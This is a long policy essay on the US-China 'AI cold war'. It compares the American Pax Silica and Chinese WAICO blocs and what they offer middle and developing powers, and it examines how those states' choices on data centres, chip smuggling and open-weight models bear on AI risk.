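# How the United States and its allies could persuade middle and developing powers to stay out of an AI cold war

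## What is the AI cold war, and what would it mean to stay out of it?

The AI cold war is a lasting contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), in which other states come under pressure to adopt one side's technology and rules and join its supply chains. The name recalls the Cold War of the late 1940s to 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies almost everywhere without fighting each other directly. The United States and China now each lead a group of states. The United States started Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Many other governments are trying to work with both countries.

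The phrase "AI cold war" predates the blocs. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces it to an October 2018 article in Wired. By August 2026 it was common in headlines. Stanciuc (2026) used it in the title of *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, a report on a leaked State Department letter to 35 partner countries.

### What the two powers are competing over

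The AI stack is the set of layers that AI depends on, from minerals, energy and chips to data centres, models and applications. Export controls have mostly targeted compute, the part of the stack made up of the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

*What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how few companies are involved in making advanced AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the fast memory that each chip needs. All of these manufacturers rely on specialised equipment, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most complex machine, which etches the finest features onto silicon. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that they can deny it to others.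 No Chinese company controls any of these chokepoints, and most of the companies that do are not American.

Most states can't afford to build the largest AI projects, which use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100 chip sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, not counting buildings or electricity.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually sells access to it online and keeps secret its parameters, the numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, and the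 leading open-weight model in that area is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Compute is far more concentrated than models are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total. Epoch AI also found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, played only marginal roles in large AI clusters by May 2025.

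For models, the gap between the two leaders is smaller, but both are still far ahead of everyone else. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. According to Our World in Data, a research publisher, the seven models with the highest estimates of training computation all come from four American companies: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. But about half of notable models have no such estimate, including many of the newest.

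### How far the comparison with the Cold War holds

The AI rivalry resembles the Cold War in its denial of technology as well as its blocs. From around 1950, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. US controls on China began with chipmaking equipment and particular companies, and since October 2022 they have covered advanced AI chips broadly. Several allies also restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment. China and the United States also court third states, as the Cold War rivals did, and both use access to AI to gain influence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls these states "swing countries" in Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026).

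The comparison with the Cold War fails first on trade. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, whereas the United States and China exchange hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, including some AI hardware. A January 2026 rule lets American officials license sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that these sales could reach one million chips. Ending all trade would hurt both countries, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

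Private companies also lead this contest to a far greater degree than they led the nuclear one, in which governments built the bombs and missiles. Companies produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and own most of the compute. A president who promises another country access to American AI therefore depends on companies to provide it.

Software is also easy to copy. Unlike a missile, an open-weight model can run in a hundred countries on the day of its release, and no government can recall it afterwards. A ministry in a third state can therefore run a Chinese model on its own servers without its government joining a bloc. Denying access works better for chips than for models, but chips still get through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025.

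### What critics say about the phrase

A review by He and Heeks covers 62 academic publications that had appeared by 2024, along with major policy documents. They point out that the term "cold war", unlike "race" or "competition", presents the other country as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures and evokes military ideas and memories of the Soviet contest.

The case for the cold war framing is serious. Most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses. Digital tools are harder to contain within a territory than missiles, and their future uses are still unclear. Governments and defence contractors are already investing heavily in military AI.

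The critics reply that the phrase exaggerates China's strength. They recall the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when American officials made policy on estimates of Soviet strength that turned out to be false. This objection is now weaker for AI models. He and Heeks cite a count of 61 notable models for the United States and 15 for China, but the figures for 2025 are much closer. The objection is still strong for hardware, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

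Critics also point out that technology companies can benefit from talk of an AI cold war, by citing a Chinese threat to fend off regulation and win public money. He and Heeks note that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the US commission whose 2021 report is often taken to represent the industry's view. These interests may explain why the phrase spread, but they do not settle whether the threat is real. Critics also worry that talk of a cold war helps to bring one about, as each government uses the other's security measures to justify its own while research ties and joint rules on AI wither. Chinese officials reject the phrase outright and blame American restrictions on a "cold war mentality".

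The most important objection for third countries is that a story about two powers leaves them out. He and Heeks report that the European Union was level with China in corporate patents, and that the rest of the world combined was ahead of either. They also found very little research on how governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America see the contest. The objection is fair for patents but weaker for compute, where two countries account for about four fifths of the total. Before either Pax Silica or WAICO existed, some of the writers in their review also warned, correctly, that third countries would have to choose sides.

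### The states in between

Here, a middle power is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses the G20 group of large economies, minus those two, as shorthand. This rough definition omits Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, and counts the Netherlands only as part of the European Union. A developing power is a low- or middle-income state whose market, minerals, energy, territory or vote matters to AI, even if it builds few models. Some states, such as India, are both. The distinction is useful because the two groups differ so much in bargaining strength. According to AI Frontiers, middle powers have some room to act, while low-income countries have particularly little leverage.

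Such states can take several positions. Alignment here means joining one side, not the AI researchers' sense of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Non-alignment is a declared policy of joining neither bloc. Hedging means dealing with both blocs so as not to depend on either, and governments often do it without announcing it. One study that He and Heeks discuss describes Southeast Asian states' decisions about Huawei equipment for their 5G networks as lighter or harder hedging, all short of taking sides. A government may also pursue sovereign AI, which means trying to control enough of its AI supply to act on its own decisions. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI has argued for building capacity in every part of the supply chain and offering this approach to countries wary of both superpowers.

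The leaders of 25 states founded the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in September 1961, at a meeting called by Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia, Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt and others. Jawaharlal Nehru of India, Sukarno of Indonesia and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana also attended. Members were to keep out of military alliances tied to the superpowers' quarrel, and they supported independence for the remaining colonies. They still dealt with the superpowers in other ways. India took aid from both, and Egypt built the Aswan High Dam with Soviet money after the United States withdrew its offer. The movement still exists, with about 120 members.

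### Three meanings of "staying out"

Telling a country to stay out of the AI cold war can mean at least three things, and they do not go together.

Staying out of the AI cold war can mean avoiding only the rival power's bloc. Under this definition, Washington would count a state that declines to join the China-led WAICO as staying out, even if it joined the US-led Pax Silica the next day. Beijing would likewise count a state that declines to join Pax Silica, even if it joined WAICO.

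Staying out of an AI cold war can mean joining neither bloc, as the founders of the Non-Aligned Movement understood it in Belgrade. Whether that remains possible depends on what the United States and China do with their technology. AI Frontiers argues that a middle power must find a patron or fall behind if the two reserve their best models and chips for a trusted circle. But a state that can pay may be able to balance between them if they sell AI more or less as others sell oil.

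Staying out can also mean neither building dangerous AI nor arming with it. This depends on what a country does, whether or not it belongs to a bloc. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give three reasons to avoid a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that joins the race may lose to its rival. The race may bring on a war, because it speeds up the development of automated weapons and leaves each side unsure of the balance of power. And people may lose control of the systems they build, in which case it would hardly matter who was ahead. They add that China does not yet appear intent on such a race, while a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that Washington start one on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

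Kazakhstan shows how much the meanings of "staying out" can differ. In June 2026 its AI minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later, Fortune reported, he was in Shanghai for the ceremony where the country became a founding member of WAICO. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. The government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, with Nvidia involved, for a "data center valley", and local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

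Kazakhstan fails Washington's test for staying out because it joined WAICO, the Chinese organisation. It is hedging, since it has joined both blocs. But it builds no frontier models, so it has so far stayed out of the race in the sense that matters most for safety. That could change if a foreign company trained a frontier model in its data centres, because Kazakhstan would then be supplying computing power for the race, even though it built no models itself. A close American ally that stayed out of WAICO but built advanced military AI would pass Washington's test while taking part in the race.

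US policy in 2026 pursues the first of these aims, keeping states out of China's bloc, while recruiting members for an American one. Stanciuc reported that the State Department, in its letter to the 35 partner countries, said they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, a condition called exclusivity. By October, according to Fortune, the department was saying publicly that it would not trust a Pax Silica member that also took a real part in projects serving "a competing vision for super intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI of every kind. President Trump insists that "whoever wins AI, wins". The United States is not asking partners to stay out of both blocs or out of the race. Kazakhstan, which now belongs to both blocs, could meet the American condition by leaving WAICO, but it would still belong to the American bloc.

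## What do the American and Chinese blocs offer, and what do they ask in return?

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which members signed, does not include the condition that they stay out of Chinese AI initiatives. It has fewer than 500 words and mentions neither China nor WAICO. Chinese state media describe WAICO's members as free to work with anyone. On paper, both blocs ask for little, and most of what a member gains comes from separate deals and pledges.

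### What Pax Silica's members sign

When the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, seven countries signed its Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). India signed in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. The State Department announced nine more parties at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), though MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten for that week.

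Counts of Pax Silica's members also differ slightly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* put membership at 24 on the day of the summit, and Kertai counted 25 by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the totals may differ partly because not every source includes those two.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly a list of shared intentions. Signatories "encourage" joint work on every layer of the AI stack, from refining minerals to building frontier models. They intend to cooperate on investment security, which usually means checking who buys into sensitive companies. They also plan to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against subsidised overproduction and dumping, and to help each other enforce rules that protect sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide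 access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration sets no deadlines, budget or penalties for inaction, and it creates no standing body.

A government could therefore sign and change very little. But the initiative is fairly clearly aimed at China. Overcapacity and dumping are standard American complaints about Chinese industry, and Simanjuntak (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute, takes China to be the unnamed source of the "coercive dependencies" that the initiative is meant to reduce.

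American partners control the main chokepoints in chipmaking, but China is strong in raw materials. It has 60% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used throughout electronics, and a near-monopoly on refining them, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. It has already used that position against Japan and the United States. This helps explain why the American-led Pax Silica, which began with rich technology producers, soon sought out countries with minerals, such as the Philippines.

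Some commentators in India saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce the chokepoints in semiconductors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than chips.

Signing Pax Silica brings a few direct benefits. Members will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass, which will speed members' shipments of AI goods through Panama by approving and checking cargo in advance. He had announced a consortium of investors in March.

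The larger benefits come from deals between Washington and individual members. The United Arab Emirates has its own AI partnership with the United States. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Washington relaxed its limits on AI chips for the UAE in July after the country gave support in the Iran conflict. The Declaration does not entitle other members to the same treatment.

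### The Philippine economic zone

The Philippines has received the most tangible offer so far. On 16 April 2026, the day Helberg announced that the country had joined Pax Silica, the State Department set out plans for a 16.2-square-kilometre Economic Security Zone at New Clark City, north of Manila. The zone, Pax Silica's first infrastructure project, is meant to combine the country's minerals and existing electronics industry with new semiconductor manufacturing and AI development, close to partners in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

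The zone should create about 200,000 direct jobs, attract roughly $70 billion of investment over ten years and bring in advanced chipmaking technology, according to forecasts presented at a Philippine Senate hearing in August and reported by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Companies would have to supply most of the money, but the Declaration doesn't require any of them to invest.

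Simanjuntak argues that joining makes most sense for a state that gets something an ordinary bilateral deal could not provide, and gives this zone as the example. But a bilateral deal could probably include an industrial zone too. The Philippines also had less to lose than its neighbours. In a 2026 survey by the Singapore research institute ISEAS, 76.8% of Filipino respondents said they would choose the United States over China if forced to pick.

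In return, the Philippines provides land, access to minerals and a more visible alignment with Washington, which are harder to value. Protesters in Manila objected in June that the country's minerals would feed supply chains "controlled by foreign corporations and imperialist powers". The zone would also give the United States and its allies a stronger reason to protect shipping in the South China Sea, where Manila and Beijing have a territorial dispute. The Australian Institute of International Affairs presents this as an advantage for the Philippines, which could use it to win firmer defence commitments. A government that wanted to keep out of military rivalry might well see it as a drawback.

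Other Southeast Asian governments have sought American trade and investment without joining. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. All three agreements include important provisions on minerals. Simanjuntak thinks such deals bring much of the economic benefit of joining without formal alignment. All three countries later became founding members of WAICO.

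### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, the United States presented a second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five governments signed it, more than had signed the Declaration. The Declaration deals mainly with supply chains, while the Statement also covers how governments should regulate AI.

Its signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and expand AI systems. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They support both open and closed models and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to other countries.

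MLex summarised the Statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That is a fair account of its purpose but makes it sound firmer than it is. A signatory could later require safety tests for frontier models without breaking any rule, though it could then be accused of going back on a shared position. Washington may value such a document mainly because it makes that accusation possible.

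Helberg said at the summit that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". In February he had promised "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and said the United States would resist burdensome foreign regulation with effects outside the country that made it, New India Abroad reported. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios was blunter that month at an international AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to Common Dreams, an American news site.

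Besides a supply-chain partnership, the United States wants support for its view that governments should regulate AI lightly and that no international body should govern it.

### The American AI export programme

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 and the Commerce Department runs, is meant to supply the technology itself. Companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications. The government can then support the packages it selects with diplomatic help and public financing, such as loans and guarantees. A buyer gets a working system from a single group of suppliers, but depends on that group and on the American government's continued permission.

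The programme and Pax Silica do not yet fit together well. When the Commerce Department asked industry for comments, some companies wanted trusted foreign vendors to be able to join the consortia. But after the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the Atlantic Council found that non-American firms still appeared ineligible, which made the programme less attractive to partners. This is at odds with the AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories talk of exporting the stack jointly. A South Korean memory maker can sell its chips to Nvidia, but it apparently could not join a consortium. Most developing countries would take part in the programme only as customers.

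Access also depends on American security policy. In June 2026 Washington abruptly, though temporarily, cut off foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models.

### What the WAICO agreement creates

China's bloc is based on a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and more have signed since. Ten of the original signatories were African and 12 were Asian, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

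*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai and intended to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, explains in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Any state can join WAICO.

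WAICO has three announced priorities, which 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua:

- helping developing countries to build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and encouraging them to build open-source software together
- supporting the United Nations' role in AI governance, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology

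WAICO's functions also include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. This could matter more than the training. Common standards make it easier to connect systems from different suppliers, but standards that follow Chinese practice also make it easier to keep buying from China.

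The treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) binds the states that ratify it. China's legislature did so on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that China was the first member to ratify and that its foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running. The duties of membership seem light in any case. 孙 and 周 report that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. That wording reassures governments that want to deal with both sides, but it also suggests that WAICO will not restrain any member's AI programme, including China's.

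### China's training places and open models

At the conference that followed the signing, Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The Group of 77, the main grouping of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, so an even split would give each seven or eight places a year. That could substantially help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

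Xi also promised centres for applying AI with regional groups, including the African Union, the League of Arab States, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China will help deploy Mazu, its AI system for early weather warnings, in 30 countries. These pledges extend beyond WAICO. Some members of these groups have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, including Singapore and the Philippines in ASEAN and India in BRICS.

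China's most valuable offer may be its open-weight models, which countries can use without joining anything. In July 2026, the month WAICO began, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if the download is free, running a model that large requires expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. At the H100's 2022 price, those chips would cost about $1.2 million. Many governments could afford that, although serving millions of users would take far more chips.

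Once a ministry has downloaded a Moonshot model, neither the company nor Beijing can switch it off, but the ministry still depends on Moonshot for better versions and on a supplier for chips. China makes too few AI chips to supply the world, so a government may want to run Chinese models on American chips. This is technically possible, but the United States or China might block it.

### Two arguments about sovereignty

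Digital sovereignty usually means a state's control over the data, networks and software used on its territory. Simanjuntak reports that Helberg has called it "backward and counterproductive" and has argued that countries should rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead.

There is a good case for this. No country makes advanced AI chips alone, not even the United States, and a state that tried to build every layer of the stack would probably spend a great deal on second-rate technology. Specialising within a group of reliable partners would be cheaper. Supporters also credit Pax Silica with diplomatic benefits. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January (though Kertai lists Israel among the December signatories).

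But the argument works only if the partners stay reliable, and some Pax Silica members do not accept it. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission told Europeans that such cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". It had adopted a package of measures under that name shortly before. A government can accept that it will never make its own chips and still want a second supplier, or a model that nobody abroad can turn off.

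China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, calls for respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI and treats the technology as a global public good, according to SESEC. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as an answer to the call of the Global South. Speaking at the same conference as Xi, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A Chinese research institute quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes China's path as open and inclusive, and contrasts it with an American one of export controls and exclusive groups.

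The Chinese case is strong on formal inclusion. China offers membership of an organisation to countries that have little say over AI, while the Trump administration rejects global governance altogether. Many governments also like the promise that nobody will interfere in how they use AI, for good reasons or bad, since it protects both states that write their own privacy laws and states that use AI to watch their critics.

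Helberg, however, is mainly criticising attempts to be self-sufficient in technology, while Beijing is mainly defending each government's right to make its own rules. A country can have that right in full and still depend on Chinese equipment, and China's use of rare earths as a weapon shows that it too will exploit dependence. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards. The Central European institute CEIAS considers China's bid to lead AI governance more aspiration than impact so far.

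### How the offers compare

| | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Signature of the Declaration, which contains no entry rules; Washington now objects to members that also take part in Chinese initiatives | Open to any state; members may work with third parties |
| Binding force | Non-binding statements | A treaty, with few reported duties |
| Money | Mostly private investment, as planned for the Philippine zone; public financing tools for selected export packages | Training places and regional centres |
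| Technology | Help with buying American chips, cloud services and models | Open-weight models for anyone; a weather-warning system for 30 countries |
| Voice in rule-making | No standing body | A Council that takes decisions |
| AI risk | No provisions on AI safety | Safety among the aims, but not a separate work priority |

The American offer is worth more to a country that can attract investment or supply something scarce. The United States and its partners have the chips, and $70 billion of investment, if it came, would far outweigh any training scheme. A poor country without minerals or a large market has less reason to expect a zone like the Philippine one, and the Chinese offer, though smaller, is easier for it to get.

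WAICO may give its members less of an advantage in rule-making than its structure suggests. Neither SESEC nor 孙 and 周 report how votes will count or who will fund the organisation. China hosts WAICO and is far ahead of most other members in AI, so it will probably have great influence even if every member has an equal vote. Pax Silica's members have no vote, but countries such as Japan and the Netherlands can bargain with the technology they control.

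### How much of either text concerns safety

Very little of the American texts deals with AI safety. The words "safety" and "risk" appear in neither the *Pax Silica Declaration* nor the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The closest the Declaration comes to the subject is half a sentence recognising that "trustworthy systems are essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". Its promise to protect sensitive technology could help keep dangerous models from thieves, although the wording is about economic and national security. The Joint Statement refers to "secure and trusted AI ecosystems" without defining "secure" or "trusted". Neither text covers testing models, reporting accidents or keeping AI under human control.

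American officials do talk about danger elsewhere. At the June summit, Helberg said that they view it "in a practical way, through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure" and to cyber security, The National reported. He described a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, so that they would not be used to attack friendly countries. That is a real safety concern, but Washington has kept decisions about releases to itself and has not included them in the documents its partners sign.

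The Chinese texts give safety more space. According to SESEC's summary, WAICO's stated aims include reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The 2023 initiative, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission, warns of risks that are hard to foresee and gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. But none of WAICO's three priorities is devoted to safety. The first two are about spreading the technology, and the third could lead to work on safety because the Global Digital Compact includes commitments on AI governance.

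Neither bloc has made its help depend on a partner's safety rules. The United States asks for secure supply chains and light regulation. China has not announced any safety test that countries must pass to receive training, and it could not enforce one on people who download Chinese companies' open models.

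## Why do the choices of these states matter for AI risk?

Most middle and developing powers will probably never build a frontier model, but they can still make AI more or less dangerous for everyone. A government may host data centres that fall outside agreed rules, or let export-controlled chips pass through its ports to another country. It may let people run models without safeguards. An AI-assisted cyberattack or an accident may start on its networks or do damage there. Its army may buy AI weapons. And if other countries agree to test frontier systems or slow their development, it may refuse to join.

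### The case that only the leaders matter

Many people who work on AI policy would give these states' choices little weight. AI Frontiers describes it as conventional wisdom that the policies of the United States, and perhaps China, matter most for advanced AI. Figures from Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, support this view. In 2025, by his figures, the two countries together accounted for more than 70% of AI investment, 61% of AI talent and 80% of breakthrough research. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that only rich states with their own AI labs, data centres and chip factories could try to build the first superintelligence.

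If they are right, American diplomats should discuss AI risk with the Chinese government or half a dozen companies in California rather than with governments such as Indonesia's.

AI Frontiers argues that countries without frontier models still greatly influence how AI changes people's lives. This is a good argument about jobs and schools, but how much these countries affect the risk of a catastrophe depends on how that particular risk builds up.

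### Risks that add up and risks with a weakest link

Some AI risks grow with the amount of compute a developer can gather, because compute largely determines how quickly it can train a more dangerous model. An agreement that covered most of the world's AI compute would therefore limit these risks even if many countries stayed out. The United States and China have about four fifths of that compute, so an agreement between them and a few other countries that host large amounts could cover nearly all of it.

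For other risks, one country with weak safeguards can be enough to endanger the rest. If someone uses AI to design a virus and releases it there, careful laws in other countries will not keep it out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 jurisdictions each have an independent 1% chance per year of a serious release, such as an engineered virus or a self-spreading cyberweapon. The chance of at least one release in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If 25 of them adopt safeguards that cut each one's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one release falls to 1 − (0.999²⁵ × 0.99⁵), or about 7%. The five jurisdictions without the safeguards account for about two thirds of the remaining risk, because they contribute roughly 5 percentage points (5 × 1%) while the other 25 contribute roughly 2.5 (25 × 0.1%).

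Even so, the partial agreement among 25 jurisdictions removes about 19 percentage points of risk, and adding the last five would remove only about four more. But this assumes that the risk in those five stays the same. If people with dangerous projects move there and raise the chance to 5% in each, the total climbs back above 24%, almost to where it started.

The 30 jurisdictions are also unlikely to pose equal risks. A single leading developer with a 10% chance of a release each year would add more risk than all five outsiders combined, so the illustration does not prove that small states matter more than the United States. It does show that they matter more as everyone else becomes safer, and most of all if they attract what others have banned.

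### Data centres and diverted chips

The best-documented routes run through Southeast Asia. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) summarised. They trained AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

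Renting chips abroad in this way was generally legal under American rules at the time, and it has become one of China's main sources of compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute, most of it from domestic companies and remote cloud access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has since tried to close the gap with a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply large amounts of compute to companies from China or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. It exempts the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites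 and social media.

The second route is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that compute equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million, which suggests that little of the trade appears in open records.

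Court cases show how the smugglers work. In October 2026, the owner of a California server business was arrested on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork, according to *5G CATS* (2026). In another case, employees of the American server maker Super Micro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company, which sent much of it on to China. Prosecutors say that inspectors saw dummy machines in place of the real servers, and that a recording shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a US government inspection, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

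American officials cannot easily stop chips from being diverted through third countries on their own. Export controls depend on someone being able to check where chips go after the sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no means of detecting such diversion. Customs officers in Penang or Singapore are much better placed to inspect shipments. After Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, the country's trade minister announced a task force in March 2025 to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). By November 2026, Malaysia and Singapore were both stepping up investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

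The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters. It covers Singapore even though Singapore joined the American bloc as one of the first signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

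These are American rules, written partly to hold China back, and few of the states concerned had any say in them. But a safety agreement would have to track the same chips. The claim that only the leaders matter is partly right here, because the smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's stock. However, Epoch AI also notes that they were comparable to everything that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A leak that size could support a secret frontier project, and the risk would then depend on the state with the weakest controls rather than on the total across all states.

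Diplomats worried about data centres can concentrate on a fairly short list of possible host states. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing for 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because everyone pays the world price for chips. So cheap electricity is rarely enough to make a developing country an exporter of computing. Buyers also want stable regulation, enforceable data rules and a host on good terms with their own government.

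### Unsafe models, cyberattacks and accidents

Anyone, in any country, who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The decisions of the leading AI powers matter most for this risk, because whether a dangerous model is available to download depends first on the company that releases it, and the best open models are Chinese. Other states can outlaw some uses and prosecute offenders, but they cannot withdraw a model once it has been released.

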